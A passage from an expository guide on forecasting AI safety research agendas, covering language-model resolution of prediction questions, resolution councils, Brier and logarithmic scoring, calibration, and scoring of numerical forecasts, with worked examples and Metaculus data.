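The published error rates of language models as judges vary widely. To resolve questions, Bosse and colleagues used three copies of an AI agent built on Google's Gemini 3 Pro, and a fourth agent, built on Anthropic's Opus 4.5, whenever the three disagreed. An expert checked a sample of 100 questions and found that the system had answered two wrongly and failed to annul two others. From these four mistakes, Bosse and colleagues estimate an error rate of 4.9% (95% interval 1.6% to 9.8%). The Gemini agents alone wouldn't have annulled any of the 1,499 questions, because they tended to accept search results without checking whether the source was admissible.

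Kota (2026), in *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution*, reports a much higher error rate. Three models judged 1,189 settled questions from Kalshi, an American event-trading exchange. Their confidence-weighted vote was right 83.4% of the time, compared with 82.4% for the best single model. The models tended to fail on the same questions. When DeepSeek's model was wrong, Meta's was also wrong 77% of the time. When the models read each other's reasoning before a second vote, accuracy fell to 76%, because some models abandoned correct answers after reading confident but mistaken reasoning.

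Part of the gap between the two studies probably comes from the questions. Bosse and colleagues kept only questions that a model had rated almost certain to be resolvable, and their agents could search the web. Kota's models worked from at most ten search results per question. Earlier, *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024) reported over 95% accuracy for a search-based resolver, with half of the discrepancies due to contradictory information online. Today's models are stronger than any of those tested and probably make fewer mistakes, but the more recent tests still show where to look for mistakes.

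A contested question may have no clear correct answer to compare a model's answer with. Wen and colleagues gave five models 259 disputed Polymarket questions, and the models agreed with the final ruling in 71% to 90% of cases. This agreement measures how well the models predict the token holders' vote, which can be wrong, as it was about the Ukrainian deal.

Kota's most useful result for a forecaster is about which questions to pass on to people. When all three models agreed and were confident, which happened on 47% of the questions, they were right 97.9% of the time. The other 53% would go to human judges. For scalable oversight, the work is divided similarly. The language model screens the papers, and the two judges read those it keeps. If it keeps 500 papers from each of the two years and a judge needs two minutes per paper, each judge will read for about 33 hours. A typical question takes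 much less time to resolve. Bosse and colleagues' expert, with AI assistance, averaged 13 minutes per question.

### A council for questions that no source can settle

Some questions about an agenda have no source that could resolve them. The consultancy Arb Research wrote a long list of AI questions for Open Philanthropy, and Metaculus opened a subset of them to forecasters, including some about AI companies' safety teams. For many of the others, Arb proposes a "resolution council", a group of experts whose judgment settles the question. One such question is whether interpretability methods alone will have predicted that a large AI system would misbehave. Arb deliberately leaves the council to decide what counts as an interpretability method. Another question is a template with blanks for an agenda and a judge. Forecasters predict whether the judge will think in hindsight that the agenda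 deserved a $10 million investment. A council could serve as that judge and so resolve the forecast of merit that a funder needs alongside a forecast of growth.

A council can also answer counterfactual questions, such as whether someone could have built a certain system with 2028 technology even though nobody tried. It can serve as a fallback too. For one question on the list, the council estimates the answer if a public benchmark's organizers stop updating it.

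Suppose a council of seven has to decide in 2029 whether scalable oversight was worth an extra $10 million in 2027. The organizer sends each member the exact wording of the question and a short briefing. The members answer separately and give reasons, and the majority decides. For a question about an amount, the council could use the median answer. Separate answers are a sensible precaution given what happened when Kota's models conferred, although people may not behave the same way.

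If the briefing takes six hours to write and each of the seven council members spends two hours on it, the verdict takes 20 hours of work. A hundred such questions would take 2,000 hours, or about a year of full-time work for one person. Using volunteers saves money but doesn't reduce the hours, so whoever runs the council has to choose which requests it hears.

The people who know most about scalable oversight often depend on it for their salaries, so a council of insiders is likely to judge it favorably, while outsiders may miss what has changed. The organizer can bias the result by choosing the members. Members who see the forecasts before they vote may be swayed by them, and forecasters who know the members may predict the members' opinions instead of the research. Choosing seven members by lot from a larger pool makes lobbying harder. The organizer can also hide the forecasts from members,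 require them to declare their interests, and publish past verdicts so that outsiders can learn how the council tends to rule.

A council also has to still exist when the question is due to be resolved. Sempere (2023), in *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI*, observes that forecasting projects tend to end when their main person leaves. A question for 2029 or later should therefore name a second organization that has agreed to take over.

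### Precise rules and what people meant

A precise rule can produce an answer that nobody intended. Someone worried about war might ask whether an incident in the South China Sea will kill anyone. If a warship accidentally runs over a fishing boat and kills a fisherman, the answer is yes. The scalable oversight question has a similar problem. If researchers on jailbreaks start sending their papers to security conferences, the count of safety papers falls, and scalable oversight's share can pass the threshold without any additional scalable oversight papers. The judges would have to answer yes, because they can consider the question's purpose only when its clauses don't cover the case, and here they do.

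Leaving the answer to someone's judgment avoids such results, but forecasters then have to predict how the judge will rule as well as what will happen. *Per-Market Information Leakage and Order-Flow Skill* (2026) describes a market about Iran in which the price of "Yes" fell almost to zero because traders agreed that a rescue operation didn't meet the criterion. The traders who bought "No" had reacted sensibly to public information, but they lost because they were wrong about how the judges would read the rule. Scoring them on this market would have made them look like poor forecasters of events in Iran.

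The main question about an agenda's growth should use the precise rule, since several people can forecast it and a stranger can check the result. A forecaster can also publish a companion question to measure how far the rule drifts from what people mean by growth. It could ask whether most of a seven-member council will say in 2029 that scalable oversight has become a larger part of safety research since 2026. If the paper count resolves yes and the council says no, the organizer can use the disagreement to write a better rule for the next round.

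### Several questions on one agenda

Another way to stay close to a concept's meaning is to split it into several overlapping questions. Sempere recommends the approach in CSET's report *Future Indices*, which combines such questions into a summary index. This costs more, very similar questions can be dull to forecast, and some concepts stay vague no matter how many questions one writes. For scalable oversight, three questions cover quite different kinds of growth. The probabilities for researchers and company use are invented.

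| Question about 2028 | Probability of yes | Invented outcome | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the agenda's share of safety papers at least a quarter above its 2026 level? | 20% | From 7.05% to 9.2% | Yes |
| Has the number of researchers (FTE) risen by at least half since the end of 2026? | 30% | From 80 to 96 | No |
| Have at least two of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI reported using it on a released model by the end of the year? | 40% | One company | No |

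The forecaster has to state in advance how the answers combine. A simple rule is that scalable oversight has grown broadly if at least two of the three answers are yes. In this example it hasn't, because only the question about papers came out yes. Perhaps the number of papers grew because AI tools made debate experiments quick to run and write up. A doctoral student who saw only the paper count would expect more new jobs than the 16 FTEs that appeared.

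A weighted index of the answers would be less blunt, but its value depends on the weights. Equal weights give 0.33 here, while putting half the weight on papers gives 0.5, so someone who chose the weights in 2029 could make the same year look weak or middling. Whatever the rule, the three separate answers should appear next to the combined one.

The combined outcome also needs its own probability. If the three questions were unrelated, the chance of at least two yeses would be

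0.2 × 0.3 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.4 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.3 × 0.4 = 21%

The first three terms are the chances of each way to get exactly two yeses, and the last is the chance of three. But the questions are probably related, since new researchers write papers. Depending on how they are related, the chance of at least two yeses could be anywhere from 0% to 45% with the same three probabilities, and the forecaster has to judge where in that range it falls.

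### A trial run on last year's data

Before publishing the question, the forecaster should give the draft to two people who did not help write it. They move every date back so that the question runs from 2024 to 2025, and each resolves it without consulting the other.

Suppose both testers find that 26 of the 370 safety papers from 2024 are on scalable oversight, a share of 7.0%. For 2025, the first finds 52 out of 744, which is also 7.0%, and answers no. The second finds 66, or 8.9%, and answers yes, because the share has risen by 26%. When they compare lists, they see that the 14 extra papers are position papers and surveys. The definition covers papers that "develop, test or analyze" a way to supervise AI systems, and the first tester thought that arguing for such a method or reviewing the literature didn't qualify. The second sentence of clause 2 fixes this ambiguity. Two new testers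 should then try the revised text, because the first two already know what the author meant.

The testers should compare their lists of papers even if they reach the same answer, since two different lists can have the same total. They should also try the fallback once, as if the tracker had shut down. If they can't get the accepted papers from the conferences' own websites now, a judge in 2029 probably won't be able to either.

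A language model can serve as an extra tester if it has to resolve the question itself. Wen and colleagues had four models predict from the rules alone which Polymarket questions would lead to a dispute, and the best was right 57% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Asking a model whether a draft looks ambiguous is therefore a weak test. It is better to have several models classify last year's papers under the draft rules, and to read the abstracts on which they disagree.

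## Scoring yes-or-no forecasts with the Brier and logarithmic scores

Suppose that in December 2026 a forecaster gives a 20% chance that scalable oversight's share of safety papers will be at least a quarter higher in 2028, and that in May 2029 the judges answer yes. The forecaster thought this unlikely but didn't rule it out, and a score turns that into a number. The outcome o is 1 for yes and 0 for no, and p is the forecast probability. The Brier score, already used for merged agendas, is the squared difference between them:

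Brier score = (p − o)²

The forecaster's score is (0.2 − 1)² = 0.64. If the judges had answered no, it would have been 0.04. Scores run from 0, the best, to 1. The logarithmic score is the natural logarithm of the probability given to what happened:

logarithmic score = ln p if the answer is yes, ln (1 − p) if it is no

The logarithmic score is the natural logarithm of the probability the forecast gave to the actual outcome. A 20% forecast of yes scores ln 0.2 = −1.61 if the outcome is yes and ln 0.8 = −0.22 if it is no. Higher scores are better, and the maximum is 0. There is no minimum, because the logarithm falls without limit as the probability approaches zero.

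| Forecast | Brier score if yes | Brier score if no | Logarithmic score if yes | Logarithmic score if no |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.9801 | 0.0001 | −4.61 | −0.01 |
| 10% | 0.81 | 0.01 | −2.30 | −0.11 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | −0.69 | −0.69 |
| 90% | 0.01 | 0.81 | −0.11 | −2.30 |

If the answer is yes, a forecast of 1% has a Brier score about 1.2 times as bad as that of a 10% forecast, but its logarithmic score is twice as bad.

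A forecaster's record on several questions is the average of the scores:

average Brier score = (1/n) Σ (pᵢ − oᵢ)²

average logarithmic score = (1/n) Σ [oᵢ ln pᵢ + (1 − oᵢ) ln (1 − pᵢ)]

Published Brier scores follow different conventions, so comparing them requires checking the formula. The original version, defined in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (Brier, 1950), adds the squared errors for yes and for no, so it is twice the modern score and runs from 0 to 2. The paper's example of ten rain forecasts scored 0.19, or 0.095 in the modern form. It rained on three of the ten occasions, so forecasting 30% every time would have scored 0.21 in the modern form, the best possible score for a constant forecast.

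### Why an honest probability scores best

Brier wanted a score that would give forecasters no reason to misreport their beliefs. Gneiting and Raftery set out the general theory in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, a 2005 report that became a journal article in 2007. A scoring rule is proper if forecasters can't expect a better score by reporting a probability other than the one they believe. It is strictly proper if they expect a worse score whenever they do so. Gneiting and Raftery trace this idea and the logarithmic score to a 1952 paper by the statistician I. J. Good.

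Suppose a forecaster believes the probability is q but reports p. The Brier score they expect is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The reported probability doesn't affect the last term, and the squared term is smallest when p = q, so forecasters get their best expected score by reporting what they believe. A report ten percentage points away from the forecaster's belief worsens the expected score by 0.01, whatever the belief is.

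For the logarithmic score, the expected value is q ln p + (1 − q) ln (1 − p). Its slope with respect to p is

q/p − (1 − q)/(1 − p) = (q − p) / (p(1 − p))

The slope is positive when p is below q and negative when p is above q, so the expected score peaks at p = q.

The absolute error |p − o| looks like a simpler alternative, but it isn't proper. Its expected value is

q(1 − p) + (1 − q)p = q + p(1 − 2q)

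which is a straight line in p. If q is below one half, the line rises with p and the best report is 0. If q is above one half, the best report is 1. A forecaster who believes that scalable oversight has a 20% chance of passing the threshold expects an error of 0.32 after reporting 20% and only 0.20 after reporting 0%. A tournament scored this way would fill up with zeros and ones. Rewarding forecasters with the probability they gave to what happened amounts to the same thing, since that is just one minus the absolute error.

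Organizers can also make a proper score improper by adding competition. *Ranking earthquake forecasts using proper scoring rules* (Serafini, Naylor and colleagues, 2021) examines a score that seismologists borrowed from betting. Each forecaster stakes a fixed sum on every question, split between yes and no according to their probability, and forecasters share the pot in proportion to what they staked on the correct answer. With three or more forecasters, people can raise their expected score by exaggerating their disagreement with the others. Suppose two forecasters give scalable oversight 40% and a third believes 20%. The third expects to gain 0.080 of a stake by reporting 20%, but 0.095 by reporting 10%. An organizer can avoid this by scoring each forecast only against the outcome.

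Propriety also assumes that forecasters want the highest expected score. If money depends on the result, a cautious person may prefer a safer report. *Some Comparisons among Quadratic, Spherical, and Logarithmic Scoring Rules* (Bickel, 2007) cites a calculation in which a forecaster with a particular attitude to risk believes an event is 90% likely but does best under the quadratic (Brier) rule by reporting 64%. Bickel's own calculations show smaller distortions in most situations, and the logarithmic score is the least affected in many of them.

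### A warning signature tested on 223 topics

*Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research* provides a good test case, because it reports enough detail to score its forecasts. In June 2026, Khanbayov and Kurban published this study of 80,814 papers from five AI conferences (ACL, CVPR, ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS). *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research* defines a warning signature with four criteria, which a topic has to meet together:

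- Recency: the topic first reached three papers a year within the preceding three years.
- Acceleration: its yearly count grew at least 2.5-fold in one of the last two yearly intervals.
- Spread: it appeared at three or more of the five conferences.
- Scale: it had between 5 and 300 papers a year.

Khanbayov and Kurban set the thresholds using data from 2017 to 2021 and applied them to the 223 topics with at least ten papers in 2022. A topic counted as growing if its best year from 2023 to 2025 had at least three times as many papers as 2022. Below, "tripled" describes any such topic, even if it later shrank.

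| | Tripled | Did not triple | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged in 2022 | 19 | 52 | 71 |
| Not flagged | 11 | 141 | 152 |
| Total | 30 | 193 | 223 |

Of the flagged topics, 27% tripled, twice the base rate of 13.5%. The signature caught 19 of the 30 topics that tripled.

Most false alarms were topics that were growing fast in 2022 and then leveled off. Federated learning, in which many devices train a model without pooling their data, peaked at 2.5 times its 2022 count, as did causal inference. Contrastive learning reached 2.1 times and offline reinforcement learning 1.6 times. Some of these were close calls, since total papers at the five conferences rose 2.3-fold from 2022 to 2025 and a topic that grew 2.5-fold had still gained share. The topics that the signature missed included interpretability, which grew 4.4-fold but failed the recency criterion because it had appeared in the data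 before 2020. A funder who relied on the signature would have overlooked one of the largest safety agendas just before it grew.

The signature produces flags, and scoring needs probabilities. The table compares four ways to convert one into the other.

| Forecast | Flagged topics | Other topics | Average Brier score | Average logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate for every topic | 13.5% | 13.5% | 0.116 | −0.395 |
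| Flags as certainties | 100% | 0% | 0.283 | −∞ |
| Flags as even odds | 50% | 5% | 0.126 | −0.401 |
| Each group's observed rate | 27% | 7% | 0.108 | −0.362 |

Someone who treated the flags as certainties would have been wrong about 63 topics (52 false alarms and 11 misses). Each error adds 1 to the total Brier score, so the average is 63/223 = 0.283. A single error makes the average logarithmic score infinitely bad. Even the moderate-looking forecasts of 50% and 5% score worse than ignoring the flags.

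The best of the four gives each group the rate at which its topics actually tripled. A skill score expresses its advantage over a reference forecast, here the base rate:

skill = 1 − (forecast's Brier score / reference's Brier score) = 1 − 0.108/0.116 ≈ 7%

A skill of 0% means the forecast did no better than the reference, 100% means a perfect score, and negative values mean it did worse than the reference. Treating the flags as certainties gives a skill of about −143%. The group rates have a skill of 8% on the logarithmic score.

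Even 7% is a best case, because nobody in 2022 could have known that 27% of flagged topics and 7% of the others would triple. Those rates come from the outcomes being forecast. *Estimating reliability and resolution of probability forecasts* warns that any method that adjusts forecasts using the same data it then scores makes the achievable score look too good. An extreme version would put each of the 223 topics in its own group, assign it its observed rate of 0% or 100%, and reach a perfect score without any foresight.

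Some leakage makes the test even easier. Khanbayov and Kurban chose the criteria partly by looking at famous cases such as large language models and 3D Gaussian splatting, a method for reconstructing scenes. Both surged after 2022, so the choice of what to measure drew on later events, even though the thresholds came from earlier data.

### Why doubling the base rate adds so little

Moving a forecast away from the base rate in the right direction improves its Brier score, but the improvement depends on the square of the move. The flags justify raising the probability by 13 percentage points for about a third of the topics and lowering it by 6 points for the rest. Averaging the squares of those moves across all topics gives an improvement of 0.008. Most of the uncertainty remains, because nearly three out of four flagged topics fail to triple.

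A forecaster can easily lose that gain. If the unflagged topics get 7%, any forecast above about 43% for the flagged ones makes the overall score worse than forecasting the base rate for every topic would. A constant forecast that is nine percentage points above or below the true base rate worsens the score by 0.008, as much as the signature improves it. For scalable oversight, where anything from 10% to 35% is a defensible base rate, finding better comparison cases could therefore improve the forecast more than finding an indicator of this quality.

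With a skill of 7%, the signature works better for shortening a reading list than as a source of probabilities. Someone looking for topics to study can read about the 71 flagged topics instead of all 223 and still find 19 of the 30 that will triple. The signature's Critical Success Index, which ignores correctly rejected topics, is 19/(19 + 52 + 11) = 23%, close to the 25% benchmark for a useful list. Flagging all 223 topics would give only 13.5%.

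The logarithmic score can also show how strong the evidence for an advantage is, even when the advantage is small. The difference between two total scores shows how much more probable one forecaster made the observed outcomes than the other did. Here the totals are −80.7 for the group rates and −88.1 for the base rate, so the group rates made the outcomes about 1,500 times as probable. That is strong evidence that the flags carry some information, though not much. But the evidence is weaker than this figure suggests, because the calculation assumes the topics are independent and the group rates benefit from hindsight.

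### Calibration and resolution

A forecaster is calibrated if events happen as often as the forecasts imply, so that about 27% of the topics given a 27% chance of tripling do triple. Resolution is the ability to separate cases with different chances. Someone who gives every topic a 13.5% chance is perfectly calibrated in this dataset but has no resolution.

Brier's data show that forecasts can have resolution without being well calibrated. In a series of 85 rain forecasts, it rained more often when the stated probability was higher, so the forecasts had some resolution. But it rained only about half the time when the forecaster gave a probability of 80% or more. The forecaster could have improved the score by lowering those high probabilities.

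The meteorologist Allan Murphy showed in 1973 how to split the Brier score into these parts. Siegert, in *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition*, gives a simple derivation. Sort the forecasts into groups that share the same probability. Group k has nₖ of the N forecasts, a forecast probability Pₖ and an observed rate rₖ, and r is the overall base rate. Then

Brier score = calibration error − resolution + uncertainty

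calibration error = Σ (nₖ/N)(Pₖ − rₖ)²

resolution = Σ (nₖ/N)(rₖ − r)²

uncertainty = r(1 − r)

For the 223 topics, the uncertainty is 0.135 × 0.865 = 0.116. It depends only on how common the event is, so no forecaster can change it. The resolution of the two groups is

(71/223)(0.268 − 0.135)² + (152/223)(0.072 − 0.135)² ≈ 0.0056 + 0.0026 = 0.008

With the group rates as forecasts, the calibration error is zero and the Brier score is 0.116 − 0.008 = 0.108. With the flags as certainties, the groups are the same and so is the resolution, but the calibration error becomes

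(71/223)(1 − 0.268)² + (152/223)(0 − 0.072)² ≈ 0.171 + 0.004 = 0.174

after rounding. Nearly all of it comes from giving 100% to topics that tripled about a quarter of the time.

A forecaster can correct a large calibration error by checking past forecasts and adjusting the probabilities, without learning anything new about AI research. Low resolution means that the forecaster can't tell which agendas will grow, and only better information helps. Adjusting the signature's probabilities can't bring its score below 0.108 as long as it sorts the topics into the same two groups.

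### Why a low score on rare events proves little

If few agendas pass a threshold, a forecaster who knows only the base rate gets a low Brier score. With a base rate of 1%, saying 1% every time scores 0.0099, and saying 0% every time scores 0.01. Both look much better than the 0.25 from always saying 50%, but neither forecaster has identified any agenda that will pass. Very common events also produce low scores. If 95% of agendas triple their paper counts, always saying 95% scores 0.0475.

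In the study of exceptional growth, about 4.3% of all sizeable citation clusters in the 2013 data grew exceptionally, so a forecaster who gave each of them a 4.3% chance would have had a Brier score of 0.041. Among clusters whose share was at its peak, the rate was 17.9%, and a forecaster who gave each of those a 17.9% chance would have scored 0.147. The second set of forecasts is no worse than the first, but its score is more than three times as high because the question is harder.

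*On misconceptions about the Brier score in binary prediction models* (Hoessly, 2025) uses simulated medical data to show that this effect can hide serious errors. In one setting, forecasts that were all ten percentage points too high typically scored 0.064. In another, forecasts that gave every patient's exact true risk typically scored 0.168. The biased forecasts scored better only because the outcomes in their setting were easier to predict.

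According to *Measuring Forecasting Skill from Text* (2020), which studies how good forecasters write, people can achieve a lower Brier score just by selecting easier questions. Forecasters who choose their own questions can do this without meaning to. The paper adjusts for difficulty by taking each forecast's score, subtracting the average score on the same question, and dividing by the standard deviation. For agenda forecasts, the simplest solution is to have everyone answer the same list of questions.

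A skill score also corrects for difficulty, provided the reference is sensible. Siegert recommends using the best forecast already easily available as the reference, which is often better than the long-run average. In Siegert's example of summer temperatures in Europe, which uses a score for numerical forecasts, a weather model's error is 37% below that of the long-run average but only 23% below that of a simple forecast based on the previous year's temperature. For agendas, a tougher reference than the overall base rate would be the rate among agendas of similar size that are at their peak.

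Skill scores are generally improper even when the underlying score is proper. Suppose the reference forecast for one question is 20% and the forecaster believes 40%. The reference's Brier score is 0.04 if the answer is no and 0.64 if it is yes. Skill is calculated by dividing the forecaster's score by the reference's, so an error of a given size counts 16 times as much if the answer is no. The forecaster therefore maximizes expected skill by reporting 4%. Gneiting and Raftery note Murphy's finding that, for the Brier skill score, the benefit of such hedging becomes negligible over many independent forecasts. The organizer should therefore calculate skill once, from the average scores over all questions, and never average the skills of single questions. Prizes should depend on the Brier or logarithmic score itself.

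### The dispute over which score to use

For a single yes-or-no question, the two scores rank forecasters in the same order, because both are better for whoever gave the higher probability to what happened. Averages over several questions can produce different rankings. Suppose one of 20 agendas triples. A forecaster who gave each agenda a 1% chance has an average Brier score of 0.0491, slightly better than the 0.0500 of someone who gave each 10%. On the logarithmic score, the second forecaster does better, with an average of −0.215 against −0.240. The 1% forecast was closer to the true rate of 5% in percentage points, but it was off by a factor of five, while the 10% forecast was off by a factor of two.

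In *The problem with the Brier score*, Jewson (2004) treats a similar disagreement as a reason to abandon the Brier score. If an event happens 10% of the time, a forecaster who always says 0% has an expected Brier score of 0.1000, while one who always says 25% has a worse score of 0.1125. Jewson calls the 0% forecast "a disaster" because it rules out something that happens fairly often. Serafini and colleagues point out that, in general, when the true probability is below one half, a forecast of zero gets a better expected Brier score than any forecast more than twice the true probability. This never happens with the logarithmic score, because a forecast of zero scores infinitely badly if the event happens even once.

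Defenders of the Brier score can reply that which forecast is better depends on how it is used. Suppose funders support an agenda only if its chance of growth exceeds some threshold, and the true chance is 10%. A forecast of 0% misleads funders whose threshold is between 0% and 10%, while a forecast of 25% misleads those whose threshold is between 10% and 25%, which is a wider range. Gneiting and Raftery show that the Brier score gives all such thresholds equal weight. The logarithmic score gives a threshold c the weight 1/(c(1 − c)), so a threshold of 1% counts about 25 times as much as one of 50%. That weighting suits someone preparing for a rare disaster, but a funder who would act on a 30% chance and not on a 2% chance has little reason to want it.

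This weighting makes the logarithmic score much better at distinguishing between small probabilities. If the true chance is 1% and a forecaster says 0.1%, the error worsens the expected logarithmic score by 25% but the expected Brier score by less than 1%, which is too little to notice in any realistic number of agenda forecasts.

A more theoretical argument concerns symmetry. Under the Brier score, believing 10% and saying 1% adds as much to the expected penalty as believing 1% and saying 10%. Under the logarithmic score, the first mistake adds twice as much as the second. The economist Reinhard Selten considered symmetry desirable, and among the rules that have been proposed, only the Brier score and its rescaled versions have it. Bickel, who favors the logarithmic score, gives more weight to the fact that it is the only one of the usual rules that agrees with the standard way of using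 evidence to update trust in competing forecasters. A forecaster can reasonably want both properties, so neither argument settles which score suits forecasts about agendas.

The strongest argument for using the Brier score for agendas is that recorded outcomes are sometimes wrong or unclear. Suppose a forecaster gives 1% to each of 20 agendas and none of them passes the threshold, but a coding error turns one answer into a yes. The average Brier score rises from 0.0001 to 0.049. One wrong answer out of 20 cannot change that average by more than 0.05, however extreme the forecasts. The average logarithmic score falls from −0.01 to −0.24, and would have fallen to −0.46 if the forecasts had been 0.01%. A forecast of 0% for the miscoded agenda would have made it infinitely bad. The same problem arises when an agenda merges with another and different resolution rules give different answers. For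 a forecast of 99%, the choice of resolution rule changes the Brier score by 0.98 and the logarithmic score by 4.6.

Supporters of the logarithmic score have a good reply. Forecasters are predicting the answer that the judges will record, so they should allow for errors. If the true chance is 1% and the judges record the wrong answer 3% of the time, the chance of a recorded yes is

0.01 × 0.97 + 0.99 × 0.03 ≈ 4%

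On this view, a forecast of 1% is overconfident and deserves a worse score. But forecasters would need to know the judges' error rate, and few agenda questions have a track record from which to estimate it. The score would then partly measure how well forecasters guess that rate, which isn't what a funder wants to learn.

Restricting forecasts to a range, such as 1% to 99%, avoids infinite scores, but the scores then depend on the range. Treating the 223 topics' flags as certainties gives an average logarithmic score of −1.31 with that range and −1.95 with a range of 0.1% to 99.9%. The organizer therefore has to announce the range before anyone forecasts.

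The choice should follow the purpose of the forecasts:

| Purpose | Main score | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Track forecasts of agenda growth, mostly between 5% and 95% | Brier | One disputed or miscoded answer has a limited effect |
| Compare forecasts of rare events with clear outcomes | Logarithmic | It distinguishes 1% from 0.1% |
| Warn of something that would be very costly to miss | Logarithmic | A forecast close to zero costs a great deal if the event happens |
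| Decide how much to trust competing forecasting methods | Logarithmic, on carefully checked outcomes | Score differences measure the strength of the evidence |

The scalable oversight question belongs in the first row because its base rate is about 20% and its answer depends on how judges code borderline papers. The organizer should therefore use the Brier score and publish the logarithmic score next to it, with forecasts limited to between 1% and 99%. The organizer should also publish every probability and outcome so that readers can calculate other scores.

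## Scoring forecasts of a number

A yes-or-no question treats a near miss the same as a complete failure. If scalable oversight has 7% of safety papers in 2026, the question about its share, which requires a rise of a quarter, resolves as no at 8.7% in 2028 and as yes at 8.8%, although only a few papers separate the two outcomes. A threshold of a fifth or a third would also have been reasonable.

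Forecasters can avoid choosing a threshold by giving a probability distribution for a number, such as the number of papers or FTEs next year. The distribution implies a probability for every threshold, so it is useful both to a funder who wants to know whether an agenda will double and to a doctoral student who only needs the agenda not to shrink.

### Three scores for a distribution

In an earlier example, the forecast was a 30% chance that the number of scalable oversight researchers would rise from 80 FTEs to at least 120 by 2028. Suppose two forecasters agree on the 30% but disagree about the rest of the distribution.

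| Invented forecasts | Below 80 FTEs | 80 to 119 FTEs | 120 FTEs or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimist | 10% | 60% | 30% |
| Pessimist | 50% | 20% | 30% |

If the count turns out to be 96, both have a Brier score of 0.09 on the yes-or-no question, even though the optimist had a much better idea of what would happen. The ranked probability score detects the difference. It calculates a Brier score at each boundary between bins and adds them up. The optimist gave a 10% chance to a count below 80, which was wrong, and a 70% chance to a count below 120, which was right:

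(0.1 − 0)² + (0.7 − 1)² = 0.01 + 0.09 = 0.10

The pessimist gave 50% and 70%:

(0.5 − 0)² + (0.7 − 1)² = 0.25 + 0.09 = 0.34

Lower is better, so the optimist wins.

The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) does the same with every possible threshold instead of two:

CRPS = ∫ (F(x) − 1{y ≤ x})² dx

F(x) is the forecast probability that the result will be x or less, y is the actual result, and 1{y ≤ x} is 1 if y is x or less and 0 otherwise. The CRPS has the same unit as the forecast, such as papers. If someone forecasts a single number with certainty, the CRPS equals the distance between that number and the result.

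In an analysis of 88 resolved numerical questions about AI, Metaculus rescaled each question's range to run from 0 to 1, which turns the CRPS into an average Brier score over all thresholds. The crowd's forecasts scored 0.096, compared with 0.172 for a forecast that treats every value in the range as equally likely.

The logarithmic score of a density is ln f(y), where f(y) is the height of the forecast's density curve at the actual result, and higher is better. A density can exceed 1, so this score can be positive, unlike the logarithmic score for yes-or-no questions. The score ignores the rest of the curve. If the count in the example had been 130, the optimist and the pessimist would both have scored ln 0.3 = −1.20, because both gave the top bin 30%. The optimist would still have had the better ranked probability score, 0.50 against 0.74, because the optimist expected a count closer to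 130.

People disagree about whether the optimist deserves that advantage. One can argue that a forecast should be judged only by the probability it gave to what happened. In a discussion of the analysis, its author wrote that scores of this kind have more appealing theoretical properties but probably add noise in practice. The two scores also treat overconfidence differently. Metaculus had a second, more elaborate method of combining forecasts that pushed them toward extremes. On the AI questions, its CRPS of 0.103 was only slightly worse than the simple crowd median's, but it did clearly worse on the logarithmic score, which has no lower limit.

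The quantile score suits forecasters who would rather write down a few numbers than draw a curve. A forecaster gives, for instance, a lower quartile, a median and an upper quartile, meaning values that the result has a 25%, 50% and 75% chance of falling below. For a quantile q at level τ, the score is

τ(y − q) if the result y is at or above q, and (1 − τ)(q − y) if it is below

Lower scores are better. A result 100 papers above the forecast's upper quartile scores 75, while one 100 papers below it scores 25, because the forecaster expected the result to fall below that quartile three times out of four. The quantile score, averaged over all quantile levels and doubled, equals the CRPS. All three scores are proper.

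### The Metaculus series on safety papers

The best-documented numerical forecasts about AI safety research come from a tournament that Open Philanthropy commissioned. In Metaculus' *How many e-prints on AI Safety, Interpretability or Explainability will be published*, forecasters predicted how many such papers would appear on arXiv in a given period. Metaculus asked this for several periods, and three of the questions have resolved.

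| Period | Forecasters | Lower quartile | Median | Upper quartile | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 14, 2020 to June 14, 2021 | 84 | 239 | 287 | 339 | 260 |
| January 14, 2021 to January 14, 2022 | 39 | 497 | 583 | 689 | 560 |
| February 14, 2021 to February 14, 2023 | 31 | 1,184 | 1,464 | 1,763 | 1,211 |

All three results fell between the quartiles, where a calibrated forecaster expects half of them to fall. That is unusually good for questions about AI. Dillon (2021), in *An examination of Metaculus' resolved AI predictions*, looked at 16 earlier numerical questions and found only two results between the quartiles. Both were counts of papers, which Dillon thought were easier to forecast because extending the trend already gives a fairly good estimate.

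The medians were nevertheless too high each time, by 10%, 4% and 21%. The two-year forecast missed by more because people expected growth to continue. Subtracting the one-year median from the two-year median leaves about 880 papers for the second year, a rise of roughly 50%. The results leave about 650, a rise of 16%. (The periods start a month apart and medians don't subtract exactly, so these are rough figures.)

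Forecasters made the same mistake about other topics. In eight similar questions on reinforcement learning, few-shot learning, multimodal learning and natural language processing, every result was below the median forecast, by three to about 1,500 papers. The largest miss was on natural language processing, where Metaculus recorded 8,066 papers against a median forecast of 9,585. The periods overlap, so this is much weaker evidence than 11 separate misses in the same direction. But *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (Prieto, 2023) also found that forecasters overestimated publication counts across the tournament, while they underestimated progress on AI benchmarks. Prieto cautioned that counts over six months may depend more on conference schedules than on growth. Most of the questions in that review also came due before or soon after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4, so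 the bias may since have disappeared or reversed.

### What the Baseline and Peer scores compare

Metaculus considered scores that use the whole distribution, but based its own on the logarithmic score. According to its *Scores FAQ*, the Baseline score compares a forecast with a flat distribution over the question's range, and the Peer score compares it with other people's forecasts on the same question. A score of zero means the forecast did no better than the flat distribution or the average competitor, respectively. Metaculus averages both scores over the time a question is open, so an early forecast counts for longer.

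For a numerical question, the Baseline score is 50 times the natural logarithm of the forecast's density at the result divided by the flat distribution's density there. On the one-year safety question, the crowd's Baseline score was 84.9, so its density at the result was typically about 5.5 times the flat distribution's. Metaculus reports that the crowd's Peer score was 26.7. On the two-year question, Metaculus reports a Baseline score of 81.4 and a Peer score of 0.3. The crowd still easily beat the flat distribution but was no better than its average member.

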